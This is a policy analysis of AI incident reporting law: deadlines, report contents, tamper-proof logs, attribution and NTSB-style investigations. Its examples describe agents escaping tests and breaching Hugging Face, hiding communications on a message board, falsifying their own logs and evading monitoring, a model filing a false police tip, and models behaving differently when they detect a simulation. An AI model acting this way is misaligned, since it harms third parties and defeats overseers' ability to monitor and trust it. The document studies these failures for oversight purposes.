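California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York will give them 72 hours, and the EU's deadlines depend on the kind of harm. These differences matter less than they seem to, because the reporting period generally starts only once a company has noticed the incident.

### How long companies have

| Rule | Time limit | First recipient | Status in late 2026 |
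|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
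| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days | AI Office | Applies to signatories |
| Rep. Moran's bill | 7 days | Commerce Department | Not law |
| Cyber incidents at US critical infrastructure | 72 hours | CISA | Awaiting a final rule |

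The California limits are in the statute, which the legal research site CounselStack publishes. Illinois's reporting duty starts on the same day as New York's but has its own deadline.

The EU AI Act requires a report only "without undue delay", but the Code of Practice sets deadlines in days. It allows less time for a cyberattack than for a death, probably because an attack may still be going on, while working out whether a model contributed to a death can take longer. The deadlines don't bind a company that declined to sign the Code, such as Meta, but it would have trouble arguing that a much slower report involved no undue delay.

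Moran's bill would also give the Commerce Department 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious reports. A stricter proposal, *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), would have developers notify an agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, so that the agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain it. A deadline that short is useful only if the agency has people on duty who can help. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026), an article on cybersecurity rules, argues for tying reporting requirements to their public policy purposes. On that approach, an emergency would justify a deadline of hours, while a report that mainly helps other developers learn could wait weeks.

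The 72-hour rule for critical infrastructure comes from CIRCIA, a law that Congress passed in March 2022 and that has yet to take effect. CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, published a draft rule in April 2024 and missed its legal deadline for the final version in October 2025. It then missed a target of May 2026, as Poireault (2026) reports in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

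CIRCIA will probably matter more for the victims of AI agents than for developers. It covers hospitals and communications providers, among others, and one security executive estimates that about 316,000 organisations will have to comply. A hospital would have to report a break-in even if it did not know that an AI agent was responsible. CISA could then hear about an incident from the victim before the developer noticed it, as the police did from Hugging Face.

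### What starts the clock

A time limit can run from the event, from its discovery, or from when a company reasonably believes that an incident has happened. A limit that runs from the event is the easiest for outsiders to check, but it penalises a company for failing to report something it didn't know about. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery.

The California reporting section doesn't explain what a company must discover for the 15-day reporting period to begin. An engineer might notice in June that an agent had evaded the company's monitoring. But evasion is a critical safety incident only if it also demonstrates a material increase in catastrophic risk, and the company's analysts might not reach that conclusion until August. The company could argue that the 15 days began in August.

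A reasonable-belief test leaves less room for this argument. CIRCIA's 72 hours would start when an organisation reasonably believes that a qualifying incident has occurred, so the organisation could not wait for certainty. Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a developer's time would also have started when it learned of an incident or of facts that gave it a reasonable belief that one had occurred.

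Reporting deadlines under the EU Code run from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI read Hugging Face's public notice on 17 July and linked its own agents to the breach on 20 July. If the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches ran from the later date, OpenAI's first report was due by 25 July.

It can also be unclear whose knowledge starts the deadline. The OpenAI staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the leaders who dealt with the failure of 5 July did not. If the deadline runs from when senior managers learn of an incident, a company with poor internal communication gets more time to report. Legislators could prevent this by starting the deadline when any employee or contractor who runs or monitors the tests learns of the incident.

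### The Philadelphia tip under each deadline

No current law clearly required Anthropic to report the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. The table assumes that one did, and that each time limit runs from discovery. Anthropic noticed the tip in late September, and the table uses 25 September as the assumed date.

| Time limit | Last day to report | Days after the tip |
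|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 26 September | 70 |
| 72 hours | 28 September | 72 |
| 7 days | 2 October | 76 |
| 15 days | 10 October | 84 |
| What Anthropic did | 7 October | 81 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic would have met a 15-day limit with three days to spare, even though the police heard about the tip 81 days after it arrived. The 24-hour limit would have brought the notice forward by only 11 days, because 69 of the 81 days passed before anyone at the company noticed the tip.

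The delay did little damage in this case. The police website filtered the tip out as spam before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). But in July, neither the developer nor the victim could have known whether the next such message would also be harmless.

A law can discourage slow detection to some extent by how it defines discovery. US health privacy rules treat a data breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not gain time by ignoring its own alerts. The rule would help less where diligence is hard to define. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly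 selected web pages. A regulator could argue that anyone who runs such an exercise on live websites should promptly check which forms the model has submitted. Anthropic could reply that no developer was reading every transcript at the time.

Better monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor the models they were testing, because there was too much data for people to read. The federal guidance published later that month warns against relying on AI monitors alone (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). It also advises companies to give affected outsiders a channel for reporting incidents to them. Such a channel would have helped Hugging Face if it had known whose agents were attacking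 it, but not the police, who had no reason to suspect Anthropic.

### Who receives reports, and whether they can act

California's Office of Emergency Services normally coordinates the response to disasters, which suits an incident that threatens lives. But the reporting section gives it no power to demand a developer's logs or stop a test. Its main option is to pass the report on to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. It doesn't have to do so, and must first strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

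The office also has to decide which reports need attention first. Singer and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. A 15-day reporting deadline makes quick sorting less valuable, because many emergencies would be over before the report arrived.

In an emergency, the 24-hour notice goes to any authority that is "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", such as a police force. This can alert someone able to help, but it leaves the choice to a company that may never have dealt with the agency concerned. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the company must then file the ordinary report as well, so a careful company would file it anyway.

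The European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has the strongest powers of the recipients compared here. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026 it can also impose fines. It has opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. Even a report with little detail is useful to the Commission, because it can demand any missing information.

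Moran's bill and the three larger proposals in Congress would give the Commerce Department a central role. Its AI centre, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), already tests models under voluntary agreements, so its staff should be better than a state emergency office at judging how worrying a report is. But this expertise doesn't give the department authority over developers.

**National security agencies.** The NSA and CISA can look for signs that a foreign government was involved and can warn other organisations about the same weakness. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to take the lead on serious threats to national security and on loss of control, because states often lack the resources and expertise. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of internal use, since those assessments are among the most likely sources of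 information about national security. The main drawback of sending reports to these agencies is secrecy, because an intelligence agency may have good reasons not to tell a victim or another developer what it has learned.

Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries once both sides have agreed on how to protect it. US officials could therefore learn about an American company's incident from the EU, which may be their best source while the company has no federal duty to report.

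California's reporting section does not require a developer to tell the victim, which is a serious omission because a victim can change its passwords and check its data, and a regulator cannot do either for it. The federal guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA treats coordination with affected parties, notice to the government and public disclosure as separate practices, so a company that has told a government has completed only one of the three. The police's complaint about Anthropic concerned this kind of notice.

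### One incident under several laws

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test, breaks into a hospital's computers in California and causes a patient's death. The agent's underlying model is on sale in New York and the EU, and its developer has signed the EU Code. The developer discovers all this on Monday 1 February 2027.

If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer has until 2 February to tell the police or another suitable authority in California. New York's report is due on 4 February. The EU allows ten days for a death but five for a serious cyberattack, so the developer should report to the AI Office by 6 February. If the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline is 3 February instead. The ordinary report to California, where the death happened, is due last, on 16 February. Illinois would also expect a report. If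 CIRCIA's rule were in force by then, the hospital would separately have to tell CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an intrusion had occurred.

The company's lawyers would prepare one account for the earliest deadline and adapt it for each authority, using the longer deadlines to correct the first version. The extra work is modest for a company with a legal department. The greater danger is that early and late reports contradict each other and each authority has only one of them.

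Cybersecurity regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA's rules into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). AI laws are newer and cover far fewer companies, so agreeing on a common form should be easier. The state laws already allow for a shared federal rule, but Congress has not created one.

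### What a report has to contain

California's reporting form asks for four things:

1. the date of the incident;
2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. "a short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

A company could complete this form in a few sentences. For an attack like the one on Hugging Face, it could give the date, cite the loss of control, state that agents under test had entered another company's systems, and answer yes to the last question. An official would learn that something serious had happened, but not whether it was over. The company may amend the report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

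The EU Code asks for much more. The first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended, at least approximately;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved, and the evidence of its role;
- what the company has done or plans to do in response;
- what the company recommends that the authorities do.

By the final report, the company must add an analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe any patterns in its monitoring, such as near misses, that might be connected to the incident.

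Arnold and Llerena listed the questions still open about Hugging Face in July, crediting some to Stephen Casper. Comparing those questions with the two sets of requirements shows how much each authority could expect to learn.

| Open question in July | California's form | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | Not asked | Partly, through the safeguards that failed |
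| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | Not asked | Yes, as part of the root cause |
| How did the models differ from the public versions? | Only whether the use was internal | Partly, by identifying the model |
| How did the company detect the breach, and how quickly? | Not asked | Not asked directly |
| Were there earlier warnings? | Not asked | Yes, if the company's monitoring had picked them up |
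| How soon did it tell the victims? | Not asked | Partly, through its response |
| Is any of the harm still going on? | Not asked | Yes, through the end date |
| When will testing restart, and with what safeguards? | Not asked | Partly, through its planned response |

Both lack a question about detection, which is a weakness because a regulator can't tell whether monitoring is improving without knowing when the incident started, when the first alert came and when someone understood it. Adding those three dates to a form would create almost no extra work for companies.

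Answers to the California questions are also hard to compare across companies. One developer might describe an escape as "unexpected network activity" and another as "loss of containment". CISA's new form for cyber incidents, launched on 9 November, addresses this problem with questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider. Mascellino reports that the form also uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' behaviour, to describe what the intruder did. CISA expects the better data to help it connect related activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents. An AI form could use similar standard categories for how agents get online, obtain credentials or communicate with each other.

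One clear advantage of California's short form is that it takes little effort to complete. Arnold and Llerena accept that officials often won't know what to ask until after a serious event, so no form can cover everything. They want agencies to have the power to set the contents of reports by regulation and to investigate when a report leaves important questions unanswered.

### A short notice, then a full report

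A regulator can get both speed and detail by asking for two reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a law could require only a simple notice at first when rapid reporting would interfere with containing an incident. The company would then submit a fuller report once it had resolved the incident, or when officials asked for it.

The summer's incidents support this design, because later findings contradicted OpenAI's and Anthropic's first explanations of their models' behaviour. A law requiring a definitive cause within days would have put those mistakes into official records, and companies might have been slow to correct them.

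A fast notice can be useful even if it doesn't explain the cause. In it, a company could tell an authority which systems the agents had reached, whether they still had access, which victims it had contacted and who was in charge of the response. On 28 July, a week after its first public statement, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used accounts on four other services. If officials had received a notice on 20 July that included a question about other affected systems, they could have pressed for that answer sooner, though they might not have received it sooner because OpenAI was still investigating.

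The EU Code is the most developed version of this approach. After the first report, a company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and then a final report within 60 days. For the Hugging Face breach, a first report on 25 July would have required an update by 22 August. OpenAI kept roughly to that timetable on its own, publishing its technical report on 26 August. The Code still requires a lot of information in a first report due within two days, and a company might reasonably leave parts of it blank.

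A company that has met its deadline with a short, vague notice has less reason to hurry with the details, and its engineers will have moved on to other work. California's law has this weakness because it requires no second report. A second deadline, even one months away, is therefore as important as the first.

### Logs that agents cannot change

A detailed report can still be inaccurate if the records behind it are false. Some of the agents in OpenAI's test falsified records of their own actions, so a company that relied on its agents' transcripts could unknowingly send a false account to a regulator.

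Under the federal guidance, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs. One common method is to store a hash of each log entry in the next one. A hash is a short string calculated from a piece of data, and almost any change to the data produces a different string. If an agent rewrites entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches, which exposes the change. An agent that controlled the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so the developer would also need to regularly send the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach, such as an auditor's computer.

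This method reveals later changes but does not stop an agent from writing a false entry. To detect false entries, investigators need records from systems outside the agent's control. The guidance recommends routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. The gateway's log would record that an agent had contacted Hugging Face, regardless of what the agent wrote about its own actions. An agent could still bypass the gateway if it found another route online, which is one reason to keep records at several points.

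Two of the guidance's other recommendations also affect evidence. The first is to give agents clear written instructions about the limits of a task. Those instructions later help to show whether an action was uninstructed, which is part of the definition of a control incident. The second is to use single-use infrastructure where possible, so that agents can't leave messages for later ones. Discarding a test machine destroys any records that exist only on it, so the company has to copy the logs elsewhere before each test ends.

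### Tying actions to a particular agent

GovAI recommends that governments require "more reliable agent attribution", meaning better ways to establish which agent took an action and who was running it. The Hugging Face breach shows why both victims and developers need this. Hugging Face had detailed logs of the attack but still did not know which model was behind it, and OpenAI recognised its involvement only after finding Hugging Face credentials among its agents' stored files.

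Inside a company, ordinary security practice solves much of the problem. The developer can give each agent its own identifier and credentials, and record both with every action. If hundreds of agents share one account, the log will show what the account did but not which agent used it. An investigator who can tell the agents apart can work out which one found the weakness, which others copied that agent, and whether any refused to take part.

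Outsiders need a visible label to identify the developer responsible for an agent. The agent could attach a signed identifier to each web request, so that the website's owner could confirm who the developer was and contact it. If the tip to the Philadelphia police had carried a signed identifier, the police could have traced it in July without waiting for Anthropic to notice.

Such labels work best for agents that misbehave while still using their normal connection, as Claude Haiku 4.5 apparently did. An agent that has escaped and is using stolen accounts could leave the label off, and the developer of an open model can't force anyone to use one. A developer can add the label at the gateway, outside the agent's control, and publish the network addresses that its tests use. Neither step identifies an agent that reaches the internet by another route, so victims will sometimes still need the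 developer to search its records.

### How long to keep the records

GovAI also recommends that governments specify what data frontier developers must preserve. California's reporting section sets no such requirement. The EU Code requires signatories to keep documentation of a serious incident for at least five years. CIRCIA's draft rule would require organisations to keep logs, technical evidence and communications about a reported incident for two years, as Poireault explains.

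These periods are long, but they cover only records of incidents that a company already knows about. Anthropic, for example, did not find the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August. If the company had routinely deleted its test records after six months, it would probably never have discovered the break-in, and a duty to preserve evidence of known incidents would not have applied.

A preservation rule therefore needs to set a minimum period for keeping all records of high-risk tests, even if nothing seems to have gone wrong. A year would have been enough for every incident described here. Once a company suspected an incident, it would have to stop deleting anything related, including staff messages about early alerts. Those messages would help establish when the company's reporting period began.

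The obvious objection to keeping transcripts is the cost of storage, since Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million of them. Privacy is a more serious objection for records of public use, which can contain people's medical questions or private messages. It matters much less for internal tests, where most of the incidents of 2026 arose and where the text comes mainly from the company and its models. Legislators could start with records of internal tests and set shorter retention periods for customers' conversations.

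## Investigating incidents and sharing the lessons

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the state reporting laws requires anyone outside the company to investigate an AI incident. If a developer's AI agents escape, the developer itself normally works out what went wrong, chooses the fix and decides how much to tell its competitors. In US aviation, an independent agency investigates the causes and publishes them. GovAI's proposals would move AI closer to that system.

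### From triage to warning others

Anthropic's models carried out four break-ins. The company was most concerned by the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. Suppose a government office had received a report while this was happening.

Officials would begin with triage, deciding which reports need attention first and who should act on them. Before investigating why the model acted as it did, they would need to know whether the package was still online, who had installed it and whether the model was still running.

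Fact-finding establishes what happened and in what order. Investigators would compare Anthropic's transcripts with records from the package repository and the affected systems, since each source is incomplete.

Investigators then analyze the causes, and most incidents have several. In this case, the test had an unintended internet connection, and the model disregarded strong evidence that it was attacking real systems. An investigation that stopped at the open connection would miss the model's reckless behavior.

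The right correction depends on the cause. Anthropic hardened its test environments, improved its monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. It also added a misconfigured exercise to its pre-release tests, to see what a model does when the only solution lies outside the permitted targets. Someone should later check that these corrections work, preferably someone who did not make them.

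Finally, other developers need a warning. The same firm built all four of the tests that went wrong, so any other customers of that firm had good reason to check their own tests.

The table compares what the law requires at each step in California and, for companies that have signed the Code of Practice, in the EU.

| Step | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Officials must review developers' reports | The AI Office decides how to respond |
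| Fact-finding | Left to the company | The company describes the chain of events; the Commission can demand documents and test the model |
| Cause analysis | Left to the company | The company must analyse the root cause |
| Correction | Left to the company, which must follow its own published framework if it is large | The company reports its response; the Commission can require changes |
| Follow-up | None | Updates until the company has resolved the incident, but no required check of the repair |
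| Warning others | Officials may pass reports to other parts of government | No routine sharing with other developers |

New York's new office could go further than California's, because it can require information gathered after an incident. The EU already has most of the necessary powers. The AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but doesn't require this after an incident.

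### GovAI's proposals

GovAI wants governments to require independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". Developers would have to plan how to fix what failed, authorities would check that they had carried out the plan, and the lessons would reach the whole industry. GovAI argues that the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons, but that a future incident could expose an important safety failure without anyone having to report it or tell other developers.

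Investigations need a threshold for seriousness, because no authority could conduct one like METR's work on the Hugging Face breach for each of the thousands of incidents that developers record. One workable rule would be to investigate whenever an agent enters a third party's systems without permission, and to let officials add the most worrying near misses.

A correction plan depends on identifying the cause correctly. For example, the OpenAI leaders who handled the failure of an internal service in early July did not know about the agents' message board. A plan they wrote that week might have made the service more reliable but left the agents free to keep communicating. An authority therefore has good reason to ask how a company identified the cause before accepting the repair.

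### How aviation investigates accidents

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, point to the investigative boards used in transport, which find root causes that inform safety measures. The best-known is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the companies.

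An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the NTSB of any accident and of certain other events, such as an in-flight fire or a flight control system failure, even if nobody was hurt. The operator can check an event against a list, whereas California's deception category requires AI developers to judge what an event reveals about future risk.

**Evidence.** The aircraft's operator must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records until investigators take over. It may disturb the wreckage only for a few reasons, such as rescuing people. The NTSB can inspect what it needs and issue subpoenas. It relies on the airline and the manufacturer for technical knowledge, so it lets them join the fact-finding as "parties". They cannot send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and the NTSB reaches its own conclusions.

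**Cause and blame.** The board determines an accident's probable cause but does not decide who is legally at fault. Courts and the FAA deal with fault in separate proceedings. Federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's report as evidence, though they can use facts that its investigators collected. This separation is one way to resolve the conflict between learning and accountability that Wei and Heim found in other industries.

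The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. In January 2025, a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The board later made 33 recommendations to the FAA and judged 11 of the responses "unacceptable" (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. The NTSB's chair said the equipment could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before.

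Companies and regulators would probably also reject some of the advice from an AI board with the same powers. But publishing the advice and the responses would at least let legislators see what regulators refused to do, and why.

Aviation also has trouble sharing its lessons. Claims Journal's *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026) reports that national agencies around the world have published too few accident reports to generate recommendations that could make flying safer. A duty to investigate incidents therefore needs to come with a duty to publish the findings.

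### Where the comparison fails

Nearly all the evidence about an AI incident is data on the developer's computers, which is easy to copy but also easy to alter or lose. OpenAI's transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. OpenAI copied the agents' message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system it ran on. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the messages but could not rule it out.

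The models are also proprietary. After a plane crash, investigators can examine another aircraft of the same type, often with a different owner, but an unreleased AI model may exist only at the company under investigation. METR could not query the main model behind the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use the model either. Restricting access to a dangerous model is sensible, but an investigator with legal powers could have asked for supervised access.

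Even with access, the behaviour may not repeat. A model can respond differently each time to the same situation, so a single transcript can't show whether an action was typical. Anthropic dealt with this by restarting its models from points partway through the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of them. Anthropic got quite different results for the three models:

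- **The research model** had stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it carried on attacking. Its restraint may have been luck.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked much less often after Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.
- **Claude Mythos 5** mostly carried on even when the evidence that its target was real became clearer, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous.

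AI developers can rerun an incident many times, which aviation investigators cannot do with a crash. But a rerun is a simulation, and a model may detect that. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to real attacks. It also searched its training data and found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

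The right fix for an incident depends on why the model acted as it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action alone does not prove that a model is misaligned, since the model may have had a harmless reason. If a model broke a rule by mistake, a simple text filter might prevent a repeat. A model that was deliberately subverting its developer would get round the filter, so the developer would need stronger and more expensive protection. The post calls the work of telling these cases apart "model forensics" and describes it as a growing field.

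Few people can investigate AI incidents, a practice Wei and Heim describe as still immature, and many of those with the right skills work for the companies they would investigate. Governments are starting to recruit. One person who worked on Singer and colleagues' report about California's law has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, while another has gone to Anthropic and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI.

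The NTSB's recommendations are influential partly because the FAA can turn them into binding rules. No US federal agency has that power over frontier developers, so an American AI board would have to persuade the companies directly until Congress created a regulator.

### What voluntary investigations can achieve

Outside investigators have already corrected companies' accounts, as METR did on the agents' motive for attacking Hugging Face. METR also got better evidence by asking for it. On its first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

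But the company decides what an invited investigator may ask. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. That question is fair, but its answer might make the company's models look better. The agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator would want to know all of this before deciding whether testing could safely continue.

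METR interviewed nine OpenAI researchers but could not collect data from the company's systems itself. It had to request the data, which is difficult for an investigator who does not know what records exist.

Companies also keep some control over what investigators publish. METR has worked under several arrangements, two of which concerned Anthropic's risks in general rather than a particular incident. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one of Anthropic's internal documents. In November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

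| METR's work | Evidence available | Company's control over publication | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August | About 1,300 transcripts, plus the agents' messages | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Some details, but nothing important to the conclusions except where marked |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | The internal report only | Anthropic could redact or veto the review | Nothing |
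| AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal access | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the most control over the October review but removed nothing from it. It removed the most in November, when METR had seen far more. Deeper access gives investigators better evidence, but it also shows them more that the company wants to keep secret. METR could still publish its main conclusions in November and state whether they depended on the removed material. Readers had to trust METR's judgement because they could not check the evidence themselves.

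METR took on the October review before Anthropic expanded its evaluators' access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its risk assessments. The company was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about evaluating its models. Anthropic believes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve, because even an unpaid evaluator needs the company's permission to evaluate its models again.

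Voluntary investigations are good at explaining what a model did when the developer also wants to know. They are less suited to examining managers' decisions, and they cannot happen unless the company invites investigators. A law could keep their main strength, specialist knowledge, by letting an authority appoint a group like METR and set the questions.

### Who sees the results

In California, the public cannot use a records request to obtain incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, or reports by employees whom the law protects as whistleblowers, according to the digest of SB 53 that CalMatters publishes. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services can share incident reports with other parts of government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Even legislators and the governor may receive versions with the company's trade secrets removed,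 according to CalMatters.

Because sharing between agencies is optional, officials could reasonably decide to keep a report to themselves, even if another agency would have recognised a pattern in it.

The public will have to rely mostly on an annual summary. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will go to the legislature and will not identify the companies or models involved. It may also omit the Hugging Face breach, the best-known incident of 2026, because California officials concluded that the breach fell below the reporting threshold.

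Anonymity is hard to preserve when so few companies train frontier models. Anyone who followed the news would recognise a description of agents attacking a platform for sharing AI models. Officials may therefore have to describe incidents so generally that engineers elsewhere learn little. It would be more useful to send other developers a separate technical notice that omits the company's name but describes the fault in full.

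EU officials must also keep what they receive confidential. Article 78 of the AI Act protects trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. But it does not prevent authorities from exchanging information or issuing warnings, so the AI Office could tell other developers about a flaw without publishing the report that revealed it.

The same article lets the EU share confidential information with regulators in other countries under an agreement to protect it. It is less clear whether a state office, as opposed to a national regulator, could make such an agreement.

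### Publishing without helping attackers or competitors

There are two main objections to publishing investigations in full. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone else attack the same systems or end up in the training data of later models. It could also reveal how a company trains its models. Anthropic cites both malicious actors and commercially sensitive facts about computing power and training as reasons for withholding safety information. In November it told METR that its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

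The second reason is only partly selfish, since faster competitors could make AI development less safe overall. But it is also convenient for the company, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is keeping something secret because it is dangerous or because it is embarrassing.

Giving different readers different information at different times resolves much of the conflict. The Frontier Model Forum wants "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Someone running a vulnerable server needs to know immediately which weakness an agent used. Other developers need to know the cause within weeks, and the public can wait longer for a full account.

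Investigators can protect details that should stay secret by redacting them. US law forbids the NTSB to release cockpit voice recordings, but the board publishes transcripts of the relevant parts. Similarly, OpenAI allowed METR to print only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in its report on the company, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases.

Delaying publication works best for security flaws. Researchers who find a weakness in software commonly give its maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix it before they publish. The same practice would suit an incident report that describes a weakness in someone else's product. But a company might take years to fix a model's reckless behavior, so waiting for a fix would be a poor reason to withhold a report about it.

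Pooling reports from several companies lets readers see how often a control fails without learning whose control it was. Wei and Heim cite the US dam industry's shared directory of incidents as a model because federal programmes, professional bodies and dam engineers all contribute to it. AI has too few frontier developers for pooling to hide which company had a famous incident, but it would work well for common near misses.

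Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that other researchers could build on its analysis, showing that companies can publish more than they usually do. According to CalMatters, a Stanford University group found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied regularly produced incident reports.

Legislators still need to settle who decides what to remove. California has a sensible rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. A company that redacts one must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Legislators could apply the same rule to investigation reports and let an official who has read the full version overrule a redaction.

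### What victims need to know

An organisation attacked by an AI agent needs some facts before anyone else does. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) writes that the federal guidance of October 2026 leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The guidance asks developers to coordinate with affected parties, but it is voluntary, so victims cannot insist on coordination. The complaint is fair in that respect, and California's reporting law has the same gap.

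A useful notice would list which of the victim's systems the agents had entered, which credentials they had taken and what they had changed or deleted. It would also include the relevant logs and name someone at the developer who could answer questions. Such a notice could have saved Hugging Face some of the work of reconstructing the attack. It matters even more to a victim that didn't notice the attack, because that victim has no investigation of its own to compare with the developer's account.

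Under a 1996 law, the NTSB must, as far as practicable, brief the families of people killed in an airline disaster on its findings before it briefs the public. An investigator of AI incidents could have the same duty towards the organisations that an agent attacked, and could ask them to check its draft report against their own records.

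## Penalties, legal protection and the incentive to report

Most investigations depend on a company's decision to report, and reporting can harm the company. Legislators can penalize companies that fail to report, reduce the harm that reporting does to them, or make it more likely that someone else will reveal the incident.

### The decision as an inequality

On money alone, a company reports an incident when

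R < p × F

where R is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers the company's silence, and F is the penalty for it.

A hypothetical developer might expect a report to cost it $50 million in lawsuits, lost contracts and legal fees, and see a 20% chance that an unreported incident would be discovered. If the fine for not reporting is $1 million, the expected penalty is 0.2 × $1 million, or $200,000, which is 1/250 of the cost of reporting. Even if discovery were certain, the penalty would be only $1 million. At a 20% chance of discovery, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to make reporting cheaper.

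This version leaves out the lawsuits and bad publicity that a company usually faces, on top of the fine, even when an outsider exposes the incident. If the lawsuits and publicity also cost $50 million, discovery would cost the company $51 million in total, and reporting would be cheaper whenever the chance of discovery was above 50/51, or about 98%. The table compares this with other illustrative cases.

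| Case | Cost of reporting | Total loss if discovered | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million fine, no other loss | $50 million | $1 million | Never cheaper |
| $1 million fine, plus lawsuits and publicity | $50 million | $51 million | 98% |
| $600 million fine, plus lawsuits and publicity | $50 million | $650 million | 8% |
| $1 million fine, with legal protection for those who report | $20 million | $51 million | 39% |

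In these examples, a $1 million fine therefore barely affects the decision whether to report, while a much larger fine or a lower cost of reporting changes it a lot.

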